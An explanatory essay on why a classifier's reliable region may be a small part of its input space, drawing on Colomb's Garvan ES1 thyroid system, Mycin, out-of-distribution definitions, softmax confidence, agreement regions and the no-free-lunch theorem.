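# Why a classifier's reliable region may be a small part of its input space, and what this means out of distribution

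## What a classifier's input space is and how fast it grows

A classifier takes a description of something and assigns that thing to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a diagnostic program matches a patient's test results to a disease. Some classifiers are lists of rules that experts write by hand, and others are neural networks that programmers fit to many examples. Both kinds accept any input in the right format, including inputs that nobody has seen and inputs that make no sense. A classifier's reliable region, the set of inputs on which people can trust it to be right, may therefore be a small part of the set it accepts.

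### Variables, cases and the attribute space

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Representation of propositional expert systems as partial functions* (Colomb, 1999). Colomb studied expert systems (programs that reproduce a specialist's judgements) that sort cases into classes. Colomb treats a variable as a measuring instrument that can report only the values on a finite list, its value set. The variable "sex", for example, has the value set {female, male}. Continuous quantities must first be divided into bands. The level of TSH, a hormone that doctors measure to check the thyroid, becomes high, borderline high, normal, borderline low, low or missing.

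A case assigns one value to each variable. The attribute space is the set of all possible cases. Writers on machine learning also call it the input space or instance space. It depends only on the variables and the values they can take, not on actual patients.

Sex, pregnancy (true or false) and TSH together allow 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 cases. Each further variable multiplies the total by the size of its value set, so n yes-or-no variables give 2ⁿ cases. Because the products soon become unwieldy, Colomb measures the space in bits, adding up the base-2 logarithms of the value-set sizes:

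size in bits = log₂|V₁| + log₂|V₂| + … + log₂|Vₙ|

Here |V₁| is the number of values the first variable can take, and so on. In the small example, each yes-or-no variable adds one bit and the six-valued TSH adds 2.58. The total is 4.58 bits, and 2 to the power 4.58 is about 24 again.

| Input | Size in bits | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 yes-or-no variables | 10 | 1,024 |
| 34 yes-or-no variables | 34 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
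| 34 variables with 2 to 6 values each (a thyroid system that Colomb studied) | 46 | about 7 × 10¹³ |
| 100 yes-or-no variables | 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 32 × 32 colour image | 24,576 | about 10⁷³⁹⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion cases a second would take 17 seconds to check every combination of 34 yes-or-no variables, and about 40 trillion years for 100 variables.

Images have far larger input spaces. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, smaller than most icons on a screen, has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Each of these 3,072 values takes one of 256 levels, or 8 bits, so the image takes 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits. The number of different images is 2 to the power 24,576, which has 7,399 digits. *Recomposed realities* (2025), a paper on animating still pictures, gives the count for a one-megapixel greyscale image as 2 to the power 8,000,000, and adds that only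 a tiny fraction of these combinations would resemble photographs.

The number of cases someone has to check depends on more than the size of the input space. In lecture slides on software testing, Kuhn describes a system with 34 on-off switches, which would need 17 billion tests to cover completely. 33 tests are enough, but only if no failure involves more than three switch settings at once.

### Combinations that never occur

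Colomb's smallest example has two variables, sex and pregnant, and three classes. It has four cases:

| Sex | Pregnant | Class |
|---|---|---|
| male | false | normal |
| male | true | extraordinary |
| female | true | plausible |
| female | false | plausible |

The second row describes a pregnant man, a patient the system's builders never expect to meet, yet the table has a class for him. Someone considered this case and chose a sensible label, but the classifier would have returned a class even if no one had. Suppose the author had written only "if female, then plausible; otherwise, normal". The classifier would then label the pregnant man normal, though no one had chosen that label for him, because "otherwise" covers every patient who isn't female.

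A function is total on a set if it gives an answer for every element, and partial if it gives answers only on a stated part of the set, called its domain. Both versions of the sex-and-pregnancy rule are total on the four cases. Striking out the second row and declaring the other three cases to be the domain would make the rule partial. A program for the partial rule would first have to check whether a case is in the domain, and return no class if it isn't. Returning no class is different from returning "extraordinary", which is itself a class.

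The claim that a combination never occurs is about the process that supplies the cases, and it can turn out false. Colomb writes the restriction as the rule that if sex is male, then pregnant is false. Equivalently, if pregnant is true, then sex is female, which Colomb says holds "at least in the experience of" the thyroid system. A clerk's error or the record of a pregnant transgender man would be an exception.

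One such restriction removes a quarter of the attribute space, however many other variables there are, because a quarter of all combinations contain the forbidden pair of values. When several restrictions apply to separate pairs of variables, the remaining shares multiply. If 34 yes-or-no variables fall into 17 pairs, each with one impossible combination out of four, the share of cases that remains is (3/4)¹⁷, or about 0.75 per cent. With 100 variables in 50 such pairs, it is (3/4)⁵⁰, or roughly one case in 1.8 million. The number of possible cases still grows with each added pair, but more slowly than the whole space. Real variables may not pair off this way, so the actual share has to be measured.

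### Training data, test data and distributions

When experts do not write the rules, an algorithm derives them from examples. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, introduces the idea with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The training data are the papayas the newcomer has already tasted, each recorded with its colour, softness and whether it tasted good. Learning produces a rule h: X → Y, where X is the instance space and Y is the set of labels. The rule is a total function, so it assigns a label to every combination of colour and softness, whether or not such papayas grow on the island.

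A classifier can label all its training data correctly and still do badly on new inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that returns the stored label for any papaya identical to one in the training data and "not tasty" for all others. It makes no mistakes on the training data, but in their illustration, where half of all papayas are tasty, it is wrong half the time on new ones. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples, the test data, and measure accuracy on those. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a widely used collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

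What connects the training examples with the test examples is a distribution, an assignment of probabilities to inputs that states how likely each is to turn up. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write it D and suppose that the environment generates papayas according to it, without the learner knowing what it is. They then define the error of a rule as the probability that it mislabels an input that D generates:

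error of h = P(h(x) ≠ f(x)), with x drawn from D

where f(x) is the correct label. An input to which D gives probability zero adds nothing to the error, whatever h returns for it.

Under the usual definition, given in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), test data are in distribution when their inputs and labels follow the same joint distribution as in training, and out of distribution otherwise. One way to depart from the training distribution is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. For example, the training photographs might show dogs on grass, while a test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, typically because a new class has appeared. If a classifier whose only classes are dog and cat is shown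 a fox, none of its available labels is correct. Similarly, a classifier that learned only to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the features that separate trucks from cars happen to match some of the dog's features (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*).

The definition is broad. A thyroid clinic that starts to serve a maternity ward receives more pregnant patients than before, and its data are out of distribution even if the clinic has seen every combination of values many times. Filling in the clinic's forms at random would also produce out-of-distribution data, most of it nonsense. Farquhar and Gal's *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* criticises the difference-in-distribution definition for this kind of reason, since researchers may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data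 in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. The paper separates four meanings of the term. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the broad definition for programs that learn by trial and reward, but adds that the label alone does not identify what has changed. Calling a single input "out of distribution" is shorthand for saying that it did not come from the process that produced the training cases.

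### From scores to a confidence

Most neural classifiers return a probability for each class along with their choice. The network first computes one number per class, which the field calls a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities. With m classes and logits z₁ to zₘ, the probability of class j is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

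*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of an image with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.1. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier chooses chicken, and its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the chosen class, is 69 per cent.

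Two features of the softmax formula matter for inputs that belong to no class. First, the probabilities always add up to 1, so even for a picture of an aeroplane, the classifier divides 100 per cent among cat, chicken and dog, and its confidence cannot fall below one third. Second, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 100 from each logit in the example gives −99.0, −97.8 and −99.7, but the result is still 69 per cent chicken. If a network gave every class a low logit because an input resembled none of them, the softmax would discard that information.

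A classifier's confidence therefore compares the available classes with each other. When one of them is correct, the confidence can be a good guide to which one, but it does not measure how familiar the input is. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) notes that confidence can stay high far from the training data, although in practice it is more informative there than its critics suggest.

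### Possible inputs, actual inputs and correct answers

People arguing about classifiers often confuse the inputs that are possible, the inputs that occur and the inputs that the classifier gets right. The possible inputs make up the attribute space, and counting them takes only arithmetic. Which inputs occur depends on the world, such as who comes to the clinic or what people photograph. Which inputs the classifier gets right depends on the classifier and on the correct labels, if there are any.

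Every input that occurs is in the input space, unless the variables were badly chosen. Within that space, the inputs that occur and the inputs a classifier labels correctly can overlap in any way. A classifier makes mistakes on some inputs that occur, which is why test accuracy is seldom 100 per cent. It can also be right about inputs that never will occur. If one pixel of a cat photograph is changed to a colour that no camera would have recorded there, "cat" is still the correct answer. Other inputs have no clear correct answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's basic model assumes a correct label for every point of the input space, but it is hard to see what the correct label would be for an image of random coloured dots when the choices are cat, chicken and dog.

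Test accuracy measures performance on only part of the input space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a network that correctly classifies 9,478 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or 94.78 per cent. This figure estimates how often the network is right on images from the process that produced the dataset, not the share of all 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images that it classifies correctly. Testing it on more images from the same source would not provide an estimate of that share.

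### The question and four answers

Views differ on how much of its attribute space a classifier can reliably be right about, and on what follows when an input comes from the rest. Colomb argues that real cases and expert knowledge occupy a very small region, so a classifier should be treated as a partial function defined only on that region. Others argue that cases share structure, so a classifier that has captured this structure can be right about combinations no one has ever seen. Salvatore and colleagues find that the images a standard network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of one class, so the network assigns vastly more images to the class than the concept covers. Another view, based on the textbook definition of error, is that mistakes on inputs that never arise do not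 matter. The practical question is then whether the inputs a classifier receives in use will keep coming from the same region as its training data.

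## The view that knowledge is confined to a region of experience

By the mid-1980s, builders of expert systems called a program brittle if it did well on ordinary cases but gave absurd answers on others. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, wrote that such programs are hard to extend beyond their designers' intended scope and usually don't detect their own limitations. Colomb later gave a reason for the second fault. An expert system contains what specialists have learned from the cases they meet, and those cases fill a tiny part of the attribute space, but the program returns an answer everywhere in it.

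### Brittleness and the dead patient

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) compares an expert system's competence to a high plateau. The system performs well up to the edge of its knowledge, where its performance drops steeply. People's performance also drops at the edge of their knowledge, but their plateau is broader and the slope gentler, because they can fall back on weaker, more general knowledge. In the paper's example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases is given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, and might conclude that the car has measles.

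Much of the debate concerned Mycin, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The doctor typed short answers about the patient's age and sex, the symptoms, the suspected organisms and the laboratory results, and Mycin recommended antibiotics. McCarthy reports that when doctors used it as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. But its rules dealt only with such things as bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, and could not represent illness or death. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) adds that Mycin had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them. It treats Mycin as typical of practical expert systems, which concentrate on a single task and often do not specify where their knowledge stops applying.

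McCarthy gives the example of cholera. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, Mycin recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up, because the diarrhoea needs treatment too.

The best-known story about Mycin is harder to verify. Colomb mentions, without giving a reference, a "famous experiment" in which Douglas Lenat answered Mycin's questions as if for a dead person and got back a course of treatment. Lenat uses a different example in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, where a user who wants help with a broken bicycle learns which kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely has. McCarthy (1986), in *Expert Systems and Common Sense*, describes an outcome that seems to contradict Colomb's story. When a user entered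 that the patient was dead, Mycin only returned "unrecognized response".

Both accounts could be true. If "dead" was not among the answers Mycin accepted, a user who typed it had not described any point in the attribute space, and the program rejected the word, as it did the names of newly discovered bacteria. A user could still have described a corpse by choosing a permitted answer to every question, and that description would have been a valid input. Only this second situation fits Colomb's explanation that the input lay outside Mycin's region of experience. Without a transcript or a first-hand report, the dead patient is best taken as an illustration. The cholera example is better documented and involves a patient who could really exist.

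### A year of thyroid tests

Colomb's own evidence comes from Garvan ES1, a system with better records, which produced clinical interpretations of thyroid hormone tests for a hospital pathology laboratory. The laboratory used it from about 1984 to 1990 on many thousands of cases a year, and towards the end it was more than 99 per cent accurate. Colomb had 9,805 cases from that late period, covering more than a year.

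Garvan ES1's 34 variables allow about 7 × 10¹³ cases (46 bits), which Colomb rounds to 10¹⁴. The 9,805 cases the laboratory saw in over a year included only 3,856 distinct ones, or about one in 18 billion of those possible. Some combinations occurred more than 100 times.

Waiting longer would hardly have helped. If the laboratory had received 100,000 cases a year, with no repeats, it would have needed 700 million years to see all 7 × 10¹³ possible cases. At roughly the true rate of 10,000 a year, again with no repeats, it would have needed seven billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed.

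Colomb expects almost all of the missing combinations to be nonsense. In a system with many variables, some matter only when others take particular values. Pregnancy, for example, matters only if the patient is female. Other variables move together, so a pregnant woman, a child and an adult man have different hormone profiles. Picking each value at random ignores these relationships. Colomb assumes, for the sake of argument, that a million cases are valid. A random case then has one chance in 70 million of being valid (one in 100 million on his rounding). An expert who looked at one random case every second, nonstop, would take more than two years on average to see a valid one.

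Colomb only supposes the figure of a million, and did not show random cases to an expert. The count of 3,856 is reliable, but it is a minimum, because another year would probably have brought more combinations. The conclusion would still hold if either number were far off. If a billion cases were valid, a thousand times more than Colomb supposes, they would fill only one part in 70,000 of the space.

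From this he infers that the process supplying the cases stays within a very small region, which he calls the region of experience, and that the experts' knowledge does too. The claim about knowledge has less support than the claim about cases. It assumes that experts know what their cases have taught them, which laboratory records cannot confirm. Compton, Preston and colleagues give it some support in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, where they remark that experts' answers become rather speculative for patterns of data outside their experience. Paul Compton also co-wrote an early paper on Garvan ES1.

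### How translation exposed the problem

Colomb arrived at the region of experience through a practical problem in translating this kind of classifier from one form to another. If-then rules may be the natural form for people to write and understand. A decision table, in which each row lists a set of conditions and the resulting class, makes it easier to analyse how vulnerable the system is to measurement errors. A decision tree, which tests one variable at a time and branches on the result, can run fast. Simple algorithms translate between these forms without changing any answers. When Colomb applied them to Garvan ES1, the translations were far larger than the originals, and the year's cases never used most of their parts.

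| Form | Size | Parts used by the 9,805 cases | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 661 rules | 661 | 100% |
| Decision table made from the rules | 5,286 rows | 653 | 12% |
| Decision tree made from the 653 used rows | 30,693 leaves | 807 | 2.6% |
| Ripple-down-rule version | 557 leaves | 557 | 100% |
| Decision table implied by the ripple-down rules | 481,803,735 rows | 680 | 0.00014% |

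Ripple-down rules let an expert correct a system case by case, by attaching an exception to any rule that gives a wrong answer. An exception may later get exceptions of its own. The translation algorithm would produce 481,803,735 rows. Colomb expects some of them to contradict themselves or duplicate others, so the true excess is smaller than that figure suggests, but it is probably still large because only 680 rows are in use.

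The growth occurs because Garvan ES1's rules reached a class through intermediate conclusions, three on average, while a decision table contains only measurements and classes. If a rule requires two intermediate conclusions, and three different sets of findings can establish each one, the algorithm has to write out all 3 × 3 = 9 combinations as separate rows. The number of rows grows exponentially with the length of the chain of intermediate conclusions.

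Trees multiply rows differently, by copying them across branches. In the sex-and-pregnancy example, the row "if female, then plausible" applies whether or not the person is pregnant, so a tree that tests pregnancy first needs a copy of that row in each branch. If a row doesn't specify ten yes-or-no variables and the tree tests all ten before reaching the class, the row becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. The paths in Garvan ES1's tree tested about 14 variables on average.

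A table of ripple-down rules grows large because it must cover the cases to which an exception does not apply. An exception with three conditions does not apply if any one of them is false, so the table needs three rows to cover those cases. If ten such exceptions in succession do not apply, the table needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows.

Colomb also explains why the translated versions had unused parts when the year's cases had used every one of the original rules. He says the system's builders had written a partial function as a total one. Because their rules were about patients who exist, they could keep the rules short by leaving out any condition that made no difference among those patients. Each omission extended a rule to combinations that no patient has. This excess is invisible in the original rules because it takes up no space there. The translation algorithms treat possible and impossible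 patients alike, so they write out rows and leaves for both.

Writing the function as a total one, defined even for impossible cases, normally does no harm because those cases don't occur. But a typing error or a deliberately false entry can still give the system a case outside the region, which it will interpret like any other.

### Describing the region with rules

Colomb's remedy is to write down the region along with the classifier, using what he calls partial functional dependencies. In database theory, one column depends functionally on another if the value in the second always determines the value in the first. A partial functional dependency holds only for particular values, as in the rule that male patients are not pregnant. Colomb calls the set of these rules K and counts a case as inside the region if it breaks none of them.

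Experts could write K by hand. Colomb instead derived it from the 3,856 distinct cases with an existing software library, and he also sets out a simple algorithm for finding the rules that have a single condition:

1. Draw a grid with a row and a column for every value of every variable. Garvan ES1 has about 100 values in all.
2. Go through the cases, and for each pair of values that occur together in a case, add one to the corresponding cell.
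3. Take a value, such as male, and look at its cells for some other variable, such as pregnant. If only one of these cells is above zero, the first value fixes the second.

For instance, if the cell for male and not pregnant contained 1,200 and the cell for male and pregnant contained 0, the algorithm, with no information about biology, would output the rule about male patients.

Rules of this kind are certain to appear when there are few cases relative to the size of the attribute space, because many combinations of values will not have occurred. Some will hold only by chance in the sample. To limit these, Colomb kept only rules with at least ten distinct supporting cases and no counterexamples. That left 332 rules with one condition, such as the rule about male patients, and 5,858 with two. He preferred the short rules because they are easier to find and exclude more. Among yes-or-no variables,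 a rule with one condition excludes a quarter of the attribute space, compared with an eighth for a rule with two.

Ten cases are weak evidence for a rule. If a rule failed for one patient in ten, ten patients drawn independently would still include no exception 35 per cent of the time. Colomb acknowledges that he has no good theory of the statistics, but argues that the threshold matters little because the number of rules hardly depends on it. That is roughly true of the single-condition rules, of which there were 382 when one supporting case was enough, but the number of two-condition rules fell by more than half as the threshold rose, from 13,384 to 5,858.

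Colomb next needed to know how many cases obey all 332 single-condition rules. He could not count them exactly because the standard method would have required about 2³³², or 10¹⁰⁰, separate terms, and removing redundant rules only reduced this to 10⁸⁹. Generating cases at random and counting those that pass was also impractical because so few would, so he generated only cases that obey the rules. The procedure picks a variable at random, gives it a random value, fills in any values the rules then determine, and moves on to a variable that is still open. He used the average number of random bits per case as his estimate of the region's size.

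In the sex-and-pregnancy example, which has one rule, choosing a sex at random takes one bit. If the result is male, the rule rules out pregnancy, so no second bit is needed. If it is female, pregnancy takes a second bit. The average is 1.5 bits, slightly below the exact size of log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, for the three permitted cases. An average of this sort tends to be too low, and the gap could be wider across 34 variables.

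For Garvan ES1 the procedure gave 25.4 bits, or about 44 million cases. The rules had reduced the space by 20.6 bits, a factor of about 1.6 million, and Colomb puts the region at roughly one millionth of the whole. The distinct cases that occurred need about 12 bits, so he calculates that no set of rules could have reduced the space by more than 46 − 12 = 34 bits. The single-condition rules achieved more than half of that.

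They still leave a loose boundary, since the 44 million cases they allow are over 11,000 times the number of distinct cases in the sample. Many of the extra cases may be nonsense that single-condition rules can't exclude, such as three test results that occur together in pairs but never all at once. K contains every case in the sample because of how Colomb built it, but it may exclude a real patient in the future if a rule held in the sample only by accident.

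### Pruning and filtering

Colomb first uses K to keep translations small. While the algorithm builds a table or a tree, it discards every row or branch that contradicts K. The result gives the same answers as the original for all cases inside the region and need not give any answer outside it. Colomb also redefines a complete classifier as one that classifies every case K allows, rather than every case in the attribute space.

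In an experiment on Garvan ES1, the algorithm started from the 653 table rows in use, chose the order of the variables slightly differently from before, and produced a tree with 46,378 leaves. Pruning those inconsistent with the 332 rules removed 90 per cent of the leaves, leaving 4,562. Only 985 of these, just over one in five, matched any of the year's cases, which fits the other evidence that the boundary is loose.

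K can also act as a filter that stops a case before it reaches the classifier, and this second use matters more for the system's reliability. Colomb describes the cases it would stop as either spurious or perhaps legitimate but outside the experts' experience. A clerk's typing error and a patient with a rare condition might break the same rule, and K provides no way to distinguish them, so a person would have to check. Compton and his co-workers proposed a related safeguard, a warning whenever a case differs from those the system has seen before.

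Coin-sorting machines have the same need. Colomb notes that a batch of coins in Europe often includes some from other countries, so a machine that sorts one country's coins has to reject the foreign ones instead of assigning each to a domestic denomination. The builders can collect foreign coins as known examples from outside the region, which a laboratory usually lacks, and these examples should make the boundary more accurate.

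### The limits of the evidence

Colomb had tested the procedures on one large problem, and he would not recommend them for routine use until many people had tried them on many problems. Some of the computations could take impossibly long in the worst case. He compares them to the simplex algorithm, a standard optimisation method that is slow on specially constructed examples but fast on most real ones.

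Colomb also names two ways the approach could fail. The region might need very many rules, each with many conditions, which would be hard to find and hard to establish from a limited sample. Alternatively, K might exclude plenty of cases without removing many rows or leaves from the translated classifier. He thinks both are unlikely, based on an argument he calls "highly informal". A system that needed so many complex rules would lack simple relationships, so people would struggle to understand it in any form. The second failure would require an odd correlation between K and the classifier.

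Photographs seem to be an example of the first failure. If one pixel is bright red, its neighbour is probably reddish too, but the neighbour's exact value isn't determined. Single-condition rules would therefore exclude very little in a large collection of pictures, even though almost every random combination of pixel values is noise. The region of experience for images may be as small as Colomb's argument implies, but his way of describing it suits variables that each take only a few values.

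The filter has had less testing than the pruning. Colomb derived K and measured its effects on the same 9,805 cases, and he reports no trial on later patients. A laboratory deciding whether to install the filter therefore can't tell from his figures how many legitimate cases it would stop or how many errors it would catch.

The region of experience also changes over time. Bobrow and colleagues describe R1, an expert system that checked and completed orders for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. Of the 2,500 rules that the developers added after the first prototype, about 35 per cent handled new types of computer. Colomb suggests letting K change with use. The system would begin with every rule that has no counterexample, however weak its support, and each new case would either strengthen a rule or refute it. Early versions would make the region too small and send many cases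 for checking, but the region would grow as cases accumulated.

### Completeness checks and Cyc

Another response to brittleness is to fill in the rest of the space, so that the system has a considered answer for every combination. Software can check a rule base for gaps, but Compton and colleagues find such checks of little practical use, because most interesting systems cover a huge number of possible patterns, experts will never consider them all, and the vast majority may never occur. For Garvan ES1, an expert who settled one case a second without a break would need more than two million years to get through the attribute space, and nearly all of those cases would match no real patient. Compton and colleagues also point out that testing on real cases before release can establish that errors will be few, but generally not what they will be, when they will occur or how much they will matter.

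*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) presents a ten-year project to give programs the general knowledge that people fall back on, by building a very large store of facts and rules of thumb about the everyday world. Some of this knowledge would be found in an encyclopedia, but more of it would be what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, such as the fact that an object cannot be in two places at once. The program would also draw analogies between distant subjects, as a doctor with no further ideas about an infection might think of it as an invading army and try to contain it.

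Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis is that coping with unexpected situations often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with a remote field. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, then experience with the same manufacturer's other products, and finally can switch the device off and on or hit it. To collect such knowledge, Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and encoded what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. For example, a writer who says that Wellington was saddened by Napoleon's death assumes the reader knows that people must be alive to hear news. The paper estimates that fewer than a million entries would bring a significant improvement, and that this would take about two centuries of working time and 50 million dollars.

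Compton and colleagues describe a classic example, which they suspect is apocryphal, of an expert system that infers from laboratory results that a male patient is pregnant, because nobody has told it that only females become pregnant. In Cyc, a person would enter that fact, and the program could use it to reject the diagnosis and look for another explanation of the results. In K, the fact appears as a zero in a grid of counts, and the program can only decline to classify the case. Cyc was more ambitious because it aimed to make programs right about situations outside their builders' experience, whereas K marks where programs should stop answering.

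Lenat and Feigenbaum concede that they have less hard evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis than for the importance of specialised knowledge. A decade later, Copeland argued in *CYC* that the Cyc project had settled basic questions too hastily. Cyc represented a substance such as gold as the set of all pieces of gold. Copeland objected that adding a member makes a different set, whereas gold would be the same substance if the world contained one more gold ring. Cyc also labelled some statements as causal without explaining what the label meant, so it had no sound way to work out which event had caused another. Copeland expected such mistakes to do little damage while the store of knowledge was small, but to disrupt the system's reasoning as it grew. On this view, general knowledge can also have faults that ordinary use does not reveal.

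## The view that structure carries reliability beyond the cases seen

Anyone who has learned long addition can add two ten-digit numbers they have never added before. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of such numbers, and nobody has practised on more than a tiny fraction of them. But the method reuses a table of 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, so a person who has learned these correctly can add every pair. The number of pairs therefore overstates how hard addition is to learn. Colomb's comparison of the thyroid cases that occurred with all the possible ones also counts combinations, so it may overstate the difficulty in the same way. If the correct labels follow a simple enough pattern, a few cases can be enough to determine the labels of all the others, including cases that never occur.

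### The agreement region

Learning theory has an exact way to state how far a set of examples reaches. It starts with a class of rules, H, that the learner is willing to consider, and assumes that the correct rule is one of them. The rules in H that label every training example correctly make up the version space. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, use the term agreement region for the set of inputs on which all the rules in the version space give the same answer:

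Agree = {x : h(x) = h′(x) for all h and h′ in H that fit the training data}

The region where all the rules in the version space agree is the largest on which any learner can guarantee correct labels. The correct rule fits the data, so it is in the version space, and any label that all the rules there agree on must be correct. Where two of them disagree, either could be the correct rule, so any label the learner picks might be wrong. A learner can abstain on those inputs.

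The guarantee applies to each input separately, so it holds whether or not the input is in distribution. It fails if the correct rule is not in H. A classifier may still be right outside the agreement region, but this is not guaranteed.

### Three assumptions about the same 34 variables

The size of the agreement region depends heavily on H. For example, 34 yes-or-no variables allow 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, cases, each with two possible labels.

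If H contains every possible rule, the agreement region contains only the cases already seen. For any unseen case, each rule that outputs yes has a counterpart that outputs no there and matches it everywhere else, so even a learner that had seen all but one of the 17 billion cases would have no basis for classifying the last one.

Now suppose that the label equals the value of one variable, and the learner doesn't know which. H has only 34 rules, one for each variable, and six well-chosen cases are enough to determine the label for every input. One way to choose them is to give each variable its own six-digit binary number, which is possible because there are 64 such numbers, and to set every variable to the first digit of its number in the first case, the second digit in the second case, and so on. The six labels, in order, are then the digits of the number belonging to the variable that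 matters. Random cases do nearly as well, since each one eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 12 random cases, the chance that any of the 33 wrong candidates survives is below 1 per cent.

Parity rules are an intermediate example. A parity rule selects some of the variables and answers yes if an odd number of them are yes. H contains 2³⁴ such rules, one for each selection. If yes is written as 1 and no as 0, two cases can be added digit by digit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, to give a third case. Under any parity rule, the label of the third case is the sum of the first two labels, added in the same way. With three variables, if 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0, their sum, 101, must have label 1, whichever variables the rule uses. A new case is independent if it is not a sum of earlier ones, and each independent case doubles the number of settled cases. Ten independent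 cases settle 1,024, and 34 settle all 2³⁴. A learner drawing cases at random would need about 36 on average to collect 34 independent ones.

| Assumed class of rules | Rules in the class | Cases that can decide the whole space |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible rule | 2 to the power 2³⁴ | 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) |
| Parity of some of the variables | 2³⁴ | 34 |
| One variable sets the label | 34 | 6 |

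Someone choosing cases in advance can't count on a yes-or-no label to rule out more than half of the remaining rules, so the number of cases needed is at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules in H. In these three examples, that many cases, rounded up, is also enough. The size of the attribute space affects the number of cases needed only through the number of rules the learner has to choose between.

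These figures apply to a learner that can obtain any case, or a random one, but a laboratory sees only the cases that patients bring. If two of the 34 variables always match among real patients, no number of real cases can separate a rule that uses one of them from a rule that uses the other. For parity rules, the agreement region then cannot grow beyond half the attribute space. The other half stays undecided because it consists of the cases in which the two variables differ, and those never occur. So the restrictions Colomb listed can also limit what a learner can infer about cases outside the region of experience, even when the learner has the right class of rules.

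### No free lunch

The few labelled cases that determine the labels of 17 billion provide very little evidence for the assumption that lets them do so. Six labels can form 64 patterns, and 34 of these match some one-variable rule, so six random labels would appear to confirm the assumption more than half the time. The evidence is even weaker for parity, because any labels on 34 independent cases fit exactly one parity rule. They determine a rule for the whole space without testing whether the correct rule is a parity. Further cases can refute the assumption, but only if they come from a part of the space where it fails.

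The general result is the no-free-lunch theorem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version by counting. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data. For any unseen input and any label, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these rules assign that label to that input. So if all rules are equally plausible beforehand, all labels remain equally likely at every unseen input.

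Their example has 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict the label for 0. Most people would say 0, because each number seems to go to itself. But the rule

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19

also fits all three observations, and it gives 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Learning theory advises choosing from a small class of rules, to avoid fitting the data by accident. That doesn't settle the matter, because each of the two rules belongs to a natural-looking class of 361, and the theory has no preference between the classes.

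Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience with past problems doesn't by itself tell us which kinds of rule to expect, because the same count applies one level up. If each past problem is a data point and the next problem is the unseen input, equal numbers of the rules that fit the past problems lead to each possible next problem. The paper illustrates this with imaginary creatures, each born with a fixed rule, that survive a day only if they label that day's input correctly. If the original population contains all rules in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

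Critics object that nobody should care about an average over all rules. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) stresses that the no-free-lunch theorem depends on treating every possible distribution as equally likely. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reports the related complaint that one common version of the theorem assumes uniformly distributed inputs, which real data hardly ever are. Both points are fair, and they explain why machine learning works at all. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), how well an algorithm generalises depends on how well it is aligned with the real world. But that alignment is an extra fact about the world, which somebody has to assume. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes this argument about the preference for simple rules that many researchers attribute to modern neural networks. What counts as simple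 depends on the language used to write the rules, and the preference is itself a substantive assumption about which rules are good.

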